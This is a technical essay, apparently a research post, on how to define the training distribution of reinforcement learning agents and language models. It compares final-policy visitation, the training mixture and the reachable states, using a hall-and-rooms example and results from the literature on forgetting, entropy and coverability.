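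It is uncertain how far this applies to on-policy training. Double-DQN learns values from stored experience and acts on the highest estimate, so a small error about a rare action can change its behaviour completely. A policy gradient method learns from sampled actions and doesn't need to estimate the value of every untried one. The experiments therefore do not show that PPO or GRPO would collapse on a frozen copy's data. They also concern continued training, and a policy that is finished and frozen cannot deteriorate in this way, so the results do not weaken the argument from deployment. They are evidence, however, against treating the final policy's states as all the data needed to maintain its behaviour.

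*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar effect in a different kind of agent, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined rollouts. In 31 tasks, passive agents, which trained only on another agent's data, generally did worse than active ones, mostly because they ended up in unfamiliar states when they had to act. In a simple maze, the active agent's training data covered the places on its final path a median of 650 times, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for the two passive agents. Letting a passive agent collect 10% of its data itself was enough to restore its performance. An adaptive schedule, which collected new data only when the agent's predictions became unusually poor, needed 5.67% on average. DreamerV3 also stores and reuses experience, so these results don't show whether the effect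 extends to strictly on-policy methods.

### Behaviour in states that the final policy rarely visits

If a language model's reinforcement learning uses only mathematics problems, the final policy's training rollouts contain no legal questions or translations. The first candidate therefore puts both outside the training distribution, although the model may have handled them well since its initial training. Several studies have measured what happens to such abilities, and most compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. The loss of earlier abilities during new training is called catastrophic forgetting.

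In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and tested them on others. The fine-tuning data were correct answers written by a larger model. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, and a negative loss means that scores on the other tasks improved.

| Target task | Fine-tuning: gain on target | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on target | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
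|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

To find the cause, the researchers removed parts of the reinforcement learning method. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the initial model made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate led to less learning but similarly little forgetting. They concluded that the on-policy data were mainly responsible.

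They also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the initial model had written, which is the closest parallel here to learning from a frozen copy. These models still forgot a lot. Fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Unlike the Atari agents, the models trained on the initial model's answers improved on the target task, but they got worse at other tasks.

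Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, turn this into a remedy. They have the latest version of the model answer some prompts from earlier tasks, then add its high-scoring answers to the fine-tuning data. They credit the benefit to the data being on-policy. But replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than the usual replay of old examples, so the quality of the answers matters too.

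One explanation for the reduced forgetting is that on-policy training changes the model less. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.6, correctly in one wording with probability 0.3, and correctly in another with probability 0.1. Keeping only the correct answers raises the probabilities of the two wordings to 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one, a measure of how much they differ, is about 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Fine-tuning on a dataset that contained only the second wording would move the model towards a divergence of 2.3.

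In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy gradient training converges to the fully successful policy that is closest in this sense. In their experiments, the divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification problem, and 71% in language models with 3 billion parameters. For the image problem, they also constructed the labels that achieved perfect accuracy with the least divergence, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On this view, on-policy data help because they keep the change small, and well-chosen fixed data can do the same. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the relationship holds in frontier models, and Chen, Razin and colleagues found that it did not always hold in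 their experiments.

Comparisons of reinforcement learning with fine-tuning also vary several other factors, including the loss and the type of feedback. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) isolates the source of the rollouts. Small student models were trained to match a larger teacher's token probabilities on answers written by either the student or the teacher, and each comparison used the same loss and learning rate. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven benchmarks outside the target tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, whoever wrote the answers. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The best average accuracy on the target tasks was 72% with the student's answers and 73% with the teacher's. The one consistent advantage of the student's answers was better performance on harder versions of the Countdown game.

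This is the best-controlled evidence against a special role for on-policy data in preventing forgetting. But it comes from distillation, where the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token may let a student learn a task in small steps. In *Retaining by Doing*, by contrast, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting during fine-tuning, but the models reached lower accuracy on the target task, even with more training. The benefit of on-policy data may therefore depend on how much information the feedback contains.

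Learning rate is also a confound in a small study by Nie from May 2026, in which a student model surpassed its damaged teacher. Harsh fine-tuning, with a high learning rate and five passes through the data, had damaged the teacher. Nie also measured how far the states visited by each trained model had drifted from those visited by the base model. The last column of the table gives the average share of the base model's scores that each trained model retained on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

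| Training | TruthfulQA | Drift | Scores retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.0% | – | – |
| Gentle fine-tuning | 29.5% | 0.0096 | 100.1% |
| Harsh fine-tuning | 24.5% | 0.0109 | 82.6% |
| On-policy distillation from the harshly tuned model | 27.5% | 0.0109 | 95.2% |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 29.0% | 0.0110 | 99.0% |

The last three models had drifted by almost the same amount but had forgotten very different amounts. The measure of drift may partly explain this, because it compared the wording of the texts and could easily have missed changes in meaning. Training on the student's own states was also not enough by itself. In a variant where the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities instead of a continuation, the student's accuracy on the target mathematics problems fell to 4.0%.

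A separate code-editing experiment in the blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* supports the result about damaged teachers. Fine-tuning had reduced the teacher's general programming ability, and it scored 28.6% on the benchmark LiveCodeBench. A student that learned from this teacher on the student's own rollouts scored 29.7%, a small difference but in the same direction as Nie's.

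Although these experiments found little forgetting, the final policy's states may not be the right place to look for it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss on an earlier task by the divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the partly written answers that the old policy visits. Penalizing divergence only on the current task protects the earlier one if the two tasks' data are sufficiently similar, but otherwise it may not. The hall example has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the agent had a decision to make inside Room B, 1,000 rollouts of the final policy would include only about ten examples of it. To check reliably whether the agent still makes that decision as it once learned to, a developer would have to place it in the room directly or go back to the states that earlier policies visited.

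## Second candidate: the mixture of everything visited during training

A developer who wants to count earlier visits can use the training mixture, the weighted average of the state-visitation distributions of all the policies that generated training data. If these policies are π₁ to πₙ, then

d^mix(s) = α₁ × d^π₁(s) + … + αₙ × d^πₙ(s)

where the weights α₁ to αₙ are never negative and add up to one.

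In the hall example, the four phases had the same number of episodes, so each phase's policy has a weight of 0.25 if every episode counts equally. The agent entered Room B 12,500 times in the first phase, then 5,000, 1,250 and 250 times in the next three, for a total of 19,000 visits in 100,000 episodes, or 19%. Room B is therefore in-distribution at the 5% threshold, although the agent enters it in only 1% of episodes under the final policy. Room C, with an expected 0.1 visits in the whole run, and Room D, with none, remain out of distribution.

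The mixture also depends less on when training stops. The last policy would have to run unchanged for another 350,000 episodes before Room B's share of the mixture fell to 5%.

### Weighting by samples, by updates or by size of update

The most obvious way to weight each policy is by its share of the samples, but a sample can be an episode or a single step. Both choices give the same weights in the hall, where all episodes are equally long. They give different weights for a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its answers grew longer during training, so its late versions produced a larger share of the tokens than of the answers.

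Many samples never enter an update, because systems such as the one in *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and several universities, discard groups in which every sample received the same reward. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), such a system normally runs several rounds of sampling per update, for example five. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, it needs 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average to produce both a right and a wrong answer. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.99.

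A third option is to weight each visit by how much it changed the network, which the absolute value of its advantage roughly measures. Suppose the agent in the hall trained in groups of 16 episodes, and each room gave a fixed reward, higher in Room A than in Room B. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so in any group with visits to both rooms, the visits to Room B carry half of the total absolute advantage, however few they are. The table, which leaves out Room C, shows how much the choice of weights matters.

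| Weighting | Room B's share | First phase's share | Last phase's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| Episodes in mixed groups only | 28% | 37% | 6% |
| Absolute advantage | 50% | 46% | 4% |

In real training, the signal from late policies may not fade this far. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that the share of discarded prompts levels off below 100% as the policy improves, because the model keeps getting some prompts right only part of the time.

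### An agent that draws a past policy for each episode

The mixture d^mix is also the state-visitation distribution, averaged over many episodes, of an agent that picks policy πᵢ with probability αᵢ at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) defines this agent.

The mixture's distribution need not match that of any policy used in training. In the hall, the mixture opens door B in 19% of episodes, while the four policies opened it in 50%, 20%, 5% and 1%. Hazan and colleagues cite a general result that a single policy has the mixture's distribution if it chooses each action in each state as often as the mixture does in that state.

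But that policy may produce different rollouts. If each episode included two trips from the hall instead of one, the constructed policy would choose Room B both times in 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6%, of episodes. The agent that draws a past policy would do so in about 7.3%, because an agent that has just opened door B is probably following an early policy and is more likely than usual to open it again. The mixture gives the right share for each state but doesn't record which states occurred in the same episode.

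### The nearest thing to a dataset

If a developer logged every rollout and shuffled the log, they would have a sample from the mixture. The mixture is the closest thing in on-policy training to the fixed dataset of supervised learning, and it fits the phrase "past training data" in the definition of pseudo-alignment.

The mixture also describes the data to which the network's weights were fitted. The final parameters are the initial ones plus the sum of all updates, and each update averages over states visited by the policy at that point in training. The final policy prefers door A because earlier policies also opened door B and received less reward. Leaving Room B out of a description of its training would omit half of that comparison.

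However, a sum of on-policy updates differs from training on a shuffled log, because the effect of each update depends on the parameters that earlier updates produced. Two runs could have the same mixture but visit the states in opposite orders. DAgger comes closer to training on a shuffled log, since it fits each new policy to all the data collected so far.

### Early data that leave a lasting mark

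Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether early data still matter after long training on later data. Their first experiments used supervised learning, where they could control the data completely. They trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered the data during the first 1,000 passes and used the full, correct dataset for the remaining 1,500.

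In the first of three alterations, the network started with a small subset of the photographs and received more after each pass, while the number of updates per pass stayed constant. In the second, all the labels started out wrong and were gradually corrected. The third was like the second, except that the wrong labels changed on every pass.

| Data in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
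|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Changing wrong labels | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Constant wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing subset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks ended with almost the same training error, but those with altered early data did worse on new photographs. The growing subset, which most resembles the data from a policy that gradually reaches more states, hurt performance the most. This is evidence against looking only at the final distribution, which was identical in all four cases.

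It is less direct evidence about order, because the alterations also changed the mixture. The photographs added last to the growing subset still appeared about 1,500 times each, compared with an average of 2,500. This moderate imbalance seems unlikely to raise the test error from 14.8% to 23.4% by itself, but the proper comparison would have been a network trained on the same photographs in the same proportions, in shuffled order.

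A follow-up experiment is better evidence that the mixture is not enough. Igl and colleagues trained networks for 700 passes on altered data, this time with a constant proportion of unaltered examples, and then for 800 on the full dataset. After the first stage, they measured how useful each network's internal features were by retraining only the last layer on the correct data. Features that gave about 30% accuracy barely affected the final result, while those that gave about 60% reduced it markedly. If only the share of bad data mattered, the worst early data should have done the most harm.

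Their explanation is that a network replaces useless features but keeps old ones that are good enough for the new data, even when better ones are possible. They also found that a freshly initialized network could learn to copy a damaged network's answers on the training photographs and then match the test accuracy of ordinary training. The damage was therefore in the internal features, not in those answers.

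Their method for reinforcement learning, ITER, applies the same idea. At intervals, a fresh network learns to imitate the current policy on current data and then replaces it. Igl and colleagues added ITER to PPO in several environments:

- In Multiroom, where the agent crosses one to four connected rooms, ITER improved performance, especially in layouts with more rooms.
- In Boxoban, a puzzle about moving boxes onto targets, agents with ITER learned much faster.
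- In six games from ProcGen, agents trained on 500 levels and then played new ones. ITER raised the average test score, and in the game Climber it did so without improving the training score.

These results fit the explanation, but they don't isolate the changing data as the cause. Igl and colleagues note that copying a network into a fresh one of the same design can improve test accuracy even when the data never change. The agents also learned from scratch, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with features learned from large amounts of text. Those features might be good enough to make the problem small, or they might be the kind of useful but imperfect features that persist.

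### Forgetting, and weights that favour recent data

The mixture can also give early data too much weight, since a network may lose an ability it had earlier in the same run. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics problems and saved eight versions during training. They compared the questions the final version answered correctly with those that at least one saved version had answered correctly.

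| Benchmark | Final version | At least one version | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0 |
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9 |

Some of this is luck. GPQA questions have four options each, so eight independent guesses would include the correct answer about 90% of the time. Luck is a weaker explanation for the mathematics results, because a model can hardly guess those answers. Li and colleagues also took 64 answers to each problem, either all from the final version or spread evenly over the eight. Spreading them raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, but by only about 4 on AIME 2025. Sampling this way is close to drawing a past policy for each episode, and an agent that does so could evidently solve problems that the final policy rarely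 solved.

One reply is to give recent policies more weight. Hazan and colleagues use a simple rule of this kind, though to build an exploratory mixture rather than to model what a network remembers. The rule gives each new policy weight η and multiplies all the older weights by 1 − η. With η = 0.5, the four phases in the hall get weights of 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and Room B's share is 10.5%. With η = 0.9, its share is 1.6%, which puts it out of distribution at the 5% threshold. As η approaches 1, the mixture approaches the final-policy distribution.

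No value of η seems right for every purpose. If the weights in the CIFAR-10 experiment halved every 100 passes, the 1,000 altered passes would have a combined weight of about 0.003%, even though they raised the test error by up to 8.6 points. A network can forget how to behave in an early state and still keep the features it learned there. Recency weights describe the forgetting reasonably well but understate the lasting effect of those features.

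### Falling entropy in language-model training

How much the mixture differs from the final-policy distribution depends on how much the policy changes and when. For language models, the usual measure of this change is the policy's entropy, which is high if the policy spreads its probability over many actions and close to zero if it nearly always chooses the same action. In the hall, the entropy of the door choice falls from 0.69 in the first phase to 0.06 in the last.

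Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy while training 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without trying to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

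Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces actions that are already likely. Reinforcing a high-advantage action concentrates the distribution if the action was already likely and spreads it out if the action was rare. Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage, and found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

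If most of the change comes this early, the mixture may be closer to the final-policy distribution than it is in the hall, since two thirds of the updates used policies with nearly the final entropy. But entropy can level off while the states visited keep changing. Islam, Bacon and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that a policy's entropy concerns its actions and affects state coverage only indirectly. If all three doors led to Room A, a policy could choose among them at random and still see only one room. Islam and colleagues therefore measure coverage by the entropy of the state distribution itself.

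Entropy also does not always fall. Cui and colleagues caution that other models and training data have shown different patterns. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on entropy: the limit on how far one update can change a probability, the use of outdated rollouts, and the diversity of the training data. The limit is usually a ratio, so it restricts unlikely tokens most. *DAPO* explains that a 20% limit lets a token's probability rise from 0.01 only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept entropy higher and improved the model's AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38.

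The problem still occurs in recent work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. In a later version of the agent, entropy rose far too high.

### Prompts that enter and leave training

When developers filter prompts by the current model's performance, the start states also change, so each term of the mixture needs its own start-state distribution as well as its own policy.

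In the tool-calling experiments in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, only about 20% of prompts produced any learning signal, and this set changed as the model improved. The researchers therefore repeated the selection during training instead of filtering the prompts once beforehand. In *DAPO*, discarding uniform groups raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest single improvement. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this kind of filter biases training towards a narrow band of medium-difficulty prompts, and instead samples more answers to hard prompts.

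Other methods remove prompts permanently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) drops a prompt from all later passes once the model has answered it correctly at least 90% of the time. *ReNCE* (2026) lowers that threshold to 80% and, among the remaining prompts, uses only those that the model currently gets wrong at least half the time. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) changes the order of prompts instead, starting with those where the model's answers agree in meaning and moving on to those where they vary.

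A permanently removed prompt resembles Room B, since early policies trained on it and the final one did not. Unlike with Room B, the developer removed it, so the final policy may still handle it well and would receive it again if a user asked the same question. There can be many such prompts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) rated 1,948 training problems by how difficult they were for a 7-billion-parameter model. One round of training raised the number of easy problems from 24 to 650 and cut the number of hard ones from 354 to 72. After two more rounds, 736 were easy and 59 were hard. A difficulty filter would have selected very different problems before and after the first round.

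### Keeping past policies to preserve coverage

Ordinary training overwrites each policy with the next, so the mixture survives only in the logs. Some algorithms keep the old policies and continue to run them. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, call such a collection a policy cover. In each round, their algorithm

1. averages the visitation distributions of all the policies so far, which gives a training mixture with equal weights;
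2. adds a reward bonus for states and actions that are rare in this mixture;
3. trains a new policy from starting points drawn from the mixture, and adds it to the collection.

The agent can reach these starting points even if every episode has to begin in the same state, by running a randomly chosen past policy for a random number of steps and then switching to the new policy.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on a task with two long corridors. At each step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end, and each correct action carries a small penalty. One corridor ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. The table shows how often each method found the better reward in 20 runs.

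| Method | Length 2 | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary PPO learned to enter a dead end immediately and avoid the penalties. With a bonus for novel states, it usually reached the end of one corridor, but its policy then became almost deterministic and it never went back to explore the other. PC-PG still had policies that entered the other corridor, so new policies could continue from there. In these experiments, PC-PG also weighted its old policies to maximize coverage, so its mixture was no longer just a record of past training.

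Policy gradient methods give little weight to rarely visited states, even though a much better policy might need to visit some of them. *Curious Explorer* (Miani, Parton and Romito, 2021) addresses this by training a series of exploratory policies. Each is rewarded for reaching poorly visited states and starts from the states that its predecessors reached. Ordinary training then starts from states drawn from the resulting distribution.

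In the hall, keeping all four policies and choosing one at random for each episode would hold Room B's share at 19% for as long as training continued. Room C would stay at one visit in a million, because none of the stored policies opens that door more often. To learn what is in Room C, the agent would need something like the bonus in PC-PG, which rewards it for going where its past policies did not.

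## Third candidate: the states some policy could reach

A developer could also count every state that some policy could reach, whether or not any policy visited it during training. A state is then in-distribution if at least one policy would reach it from the training start states with probability above some small threshold. In the hall, Rooms A, B and C qualify because for each of their doors there is a policy that always opens it, but Room D does not because no policy can get in.

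This set depends only on the environment and its start states, so it is the same no matter when training stops. It also suits an outside evaluator who can run the environment but can't see the training logs, because even without knowing which rooms earlier policies visited, the evaluator can work out which ones they might have visited.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reachability to divide an environment's states into three sets. Their threshold α is a small probability, 5% in the last column of the table.

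| Set | Which states it contains | Name for good performance there | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Those the trained policy reaches with probability above α | Repetition | A |
| Off-policy | Those that only other policies reach with probability above α | Interpolation | B and C |
| Unreachable | Those that no policy reaches with probability above α | Extrapolation | D |

An agent performs well when its estimate of its future reward is close to the reward it goes on to earn, and that reward is close to the maximum.

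Unreachable states can be ordinary. In one of their examples, the agent moves one column to the right at every step of a grid, so it can never be in the upper left corner, though it could easily get to the goal from there. But something counts as a state only if the environment's rules determine what happens next from it. A screen of random pixels is therefore not an unreachable state of a video game, and Room D is an unreachable state of the building only if the rules cover what happens inside it.

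Witty and colleagues treat extrapolation as the real test of generalization. An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table and explores until it has visited every reachable state could act perfectly in all on-policy and off-policy states from memory alone. This possibility is also the best argument for drawing the boundary of the training distribution around the reachable states, since good behaviour in a reachable state might always be the result of direct training on it.

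### Experiments with Amidar

Witty and colleagues ran their main experiments on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of line segments and scores for crossing each one for the first time. Contact with any of five enemies ends the episode. They wrote their own version so that they could edit the game's state, and trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are off-policy learners from the same family as Ostrovski and colleagues' Atari agents.

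They produced off-policy states by starting the agent partway through a game played by a human or a different agent, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions in its own game. They produced unreachable states by editing the board before the game began: removing up to four enemies, moving one enemy along its track, adding a line segment, marking up to four segments as already filled, or putting the player in a new starting position. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) points out that no action in the game adds or removes an enemy, so a board with four enemies can never occur in training.

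In the most striking case, one segment of an otherwise normal board was already filled. The agent was slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell to about a tenth. With filled segments or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often crossed no segments before the episode ended. It also overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, whereas its errors in normal play were small.

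These boards might have been harder, so the researchers trained separate agents on each kind of edit. Those agents earned 77% of the normal reward with filled segments and 90% with new starting positions, which rules out difficulty as the main explanation for those two edits. With enemies removed, they earned only 14%, so a low score on those boards is weak evidence about generalization.

The most effective remedy was to begin every training episode with 50 random actions. This nearly doubled the agent's total reward from human starting points and in all the unreachable conditions. The result is surprising because random actions can only add reachable states to the training data.

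The experiments covered one game and an older type of agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) later tested more algorithms, including the on-policy method PPO, on simplified versions of Atari games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 games, and the others generally lost more. More than 120 people took the same kind of test after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, and their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games.

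So the brittleness is not limited to Amidar or DQNs. But many of these simplifications change the rules, for example by stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross, which Witty and colleagues would call transfer to a new environment. Others change only the state, for example by moving the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels. Architecture also mattered, since IMPALA's average score on the modified games was still above the human level.

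Agents can fail in reachable states too. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how a policy's own routine creates misleading correlations. If an agent always reaches a junction on its tenth step, it can learn to turn left on step ten without looking at the junction. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, explains that such shortcuts work only on the agent's usual paths, and that an agent that arrived two steps late would turn in the wrong place. A state can therefore be in-distribution by the reachability definition even though the policy has learned nothing useful about it.

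### Why extra reachable states help

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, define reachability without a threshold, so any probability above zero is enough. An agent then cannot leave the reachable set by acting. If a deployed agent starts in a reachable state and the rules are the same as in training, it will meet only reachable states, even if its policy has changed since. The states of the final policy have no such property, because a slightly different policy may leave them. (A threshold weakens the guarantee. Two independent chance events of 10% each pass a 5% threshold, but they happen together only 1% of the time.)

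A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state will therefore handle any new reachable start state without having to generalize. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with DQNs in a small grid of four connected rooms. They trained on 40 start states and varied how long the agent kept exploring at random. Longer exploration barely affected training performance, but it made the policy optimal in more of the reachable states and raised its score when the agent started somewhere new in a familiar layout. It also helped when the doorways moved, which made the test states unreachable. The argument about optimal policies does not explain this improvement.

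*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, using a cross-shaped grid with the goal at its centre. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts on a different arm and the background has a different colour. Suppose the background is red when the agent starts on the northern arm. The best route from there goes straight down, so every state on it is red and the correct action is always "down". Each of the other three routes likewise has its own colour and direction. A policy that used only the colour could choose every action correctly in training, but it would have no basis for choosing an action on a white background.

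The agent can also step from the tip of one arm to the tip of the next, and the background keeps its colour throughout the episode. All four arms are therefore reachable in all four colours, although the best routes include only 4 of these 16 combinations. Across all 16, each colour occurs with all four correct actions, so colour no longer predicts the action and the policy has to rely on the agent's position in the grid. It can still do this when the background is white. Training on more reachable states therefore makes success on a white background more likely, even though no action during training could have produced one.

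On-policy training makes the problem worse, because a policy that has solved the four tasks visits almost no states off the best routes. Explore-Go, the paper's method, begins each training episode with an exploration phase of random length. The main policy then takes over from wherever the agent ended up, and it is updated only on its own steps. The learning algorithm therefore receives ordinary on-policy rollouts with a wider range of start states. Explore-Go changes only ρ₀ in the formula for the probability of a rollout.

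On the cross, the exploration phase consisted of up to eight random steps. PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly than PPO alone and reached similar training performance, but it did significantly better on new background colours. Procgen is a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. When agents trained on 200 levels of each game, Explore-Go appeared to improve scores on new levels in three games and lower them in two, with no significant difference in the other 11. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect their exploring agent was too weak to find varied states.

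In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) report clearer gains. Explore-Go improved performance on unreachable tasks in the four-room grid, with both DQN and PPO, and in a first-person maze. Some DQN agents that explored throughout training covered more of the reachable states and actions than those with Explore-Go, but did worse on the unreachable tasks. Their value estimates were also less accurate, probably because exploration often took them to states where they had seldom tried the action they would normally prefer. With Explore-Go, the main policy acts from each new starting point and learns what its own choices lead to. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the effects of accuracy and coverage.

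### A test state can be unreachable and in-distribution

Both Explore-Go papers call the unreachable test tasks in-distribution because the same random source generated the training and test tasks. This is the sense used in supervised learning, and it applies to tasks, or start states, regardless of which policy the agent follows.

In this task-sampling sense, whether Room D is in distribution depends on how the building was generated. Suppose a program generates buildings with four rooms and gives each room a door with probability 0.75, and the training building happened to get no door to Room D. About 32% of the program's buildings have all four doors. If the developer tests the agent in one of those, Room D is in distribution even though no policy could have entered it during training. If the program instead never gives Room D a door, the room is out of distribution in this sense too.

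Conversely, if the source generates only episodes that begin in the hall, an episode that began inside Room C would start out of distribution, even though its starting state is reachable.

With language models, the two senses differ for every new prompt. The model only appends tokens, so no policy can turn one training prompt into another. A held-out prompt and every partial answer to it are therefore unreachable, however closely the prompt resembles the training prompts. A developer who reports good results on in-distribution test questions is normally using the task-sampling sense. Anyone who uses reachability has to specify whether "the training start states" are the prompts in the file or all the prompts the source could have produced.

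### Coverability

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, quantify how much there is to reach. Let d^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at a given step of the episode, and let μ be a distribution over states and actions from which a learner might draw its data. If π produces some state-action pair ten times as often as μ does, the ratio of d^π to μ for that pair is 10. The largest ratio over all pairs and all policies in a class Π measures how badly μ can under-represent a pair that one of those policies produces.

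Coverability is the value of this largest ratio for the best possible μ:

C = min over μ of [ max over π, s, a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ]

If C differs between the steps of an episode, the highest value is used. C is a property of the environment and the policy class, unlike the same ratio computed for the data a run collected. That second ratio bears on what training can correct.

Xie and colleagues show that coverability equals what they call cumulative reachability, the sum of the highest probabilities that any policy can give to each pair:

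C = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ max over π of d^π(s, a)

If no ratio exceeds C, each pair's highest probability is at most C × μ(s, a). The values of μ add up to 1, so these highest probabilities add up to at most C. Conversely, if μ is proportional to the highest probabilities, the largest ratio equals their sum.

In the hall, counting rooms only, Rooms A, B and C each add 1 to the coverability, because for each of them some policy reaches it with probability 1. Room D adds 0 because no policy reaches it, so the coverability is 3. The best μ gives a third of the data to each reachable room. A policy that always opens door A then visits Room A with probability 1, which is three times its share of the data.

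Low coverability makes efficient learning possible. In the main theorem, the total reward a learner loses relative to the best policy over T episodes grows roughly as √(C × T), so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But the theorem applies to an algorithm that explores deliberately, by always trying the policy that looks best under its most optimistic estimates, and the proof requires a strong assumption about the functions that represent those estimates. Ordinary policy gradient training has no such guarantee. The hall's coverability was 3 during all four phases of training, yet the agent probably never saw Room C.

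Coverability also avoids a difficulty with the final-policy distribution, where the result depended on how finely one divides the world into states. Suppose the agent sees each room through a camera that produces one of a million equally likely images. There are now three million reachable images, and no single image would pass a 5% threshold. The coverability is still 3, because the probabilities of a room's images add up to the probability of the room. Xie and colleagues prove that coverability never rises when the agent receives richer observations of this kind, or when the environment includes random events the agent cannot influence.

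### When every string is reachable

This whole approach has a serious problem when applied to language models. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability unless the developer masks some of them. It therefore gives a positive probability to every possible answer within the length limit, which *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) found to be the main constraint on coverage for one model. Without a threshold, all of these answers to a training prompt are reachable, even gibberish, so calling them in-distribution tells a developer almost nothing about what the model trained on.

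Coverability is no more selective here. Appending a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so for any text there is a policy that writes it with certainty, and each text adds 1 to the sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, so coverability at the tenth step is also about 10⁴⁷. The result about camera images does not help, because the policy chooses the tokens itself.

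Setting a minimum probability for reaching a state excludes little if any policy counts. For any given text, there is a policy that always writes it, so the text passes every threshold. A threshold excludes only states that depend on luck in the environment. In the hall, door C opens every time, so Room C passes. If the door were jammed and opened once in a million attempts, a threshold would rule out Room C.

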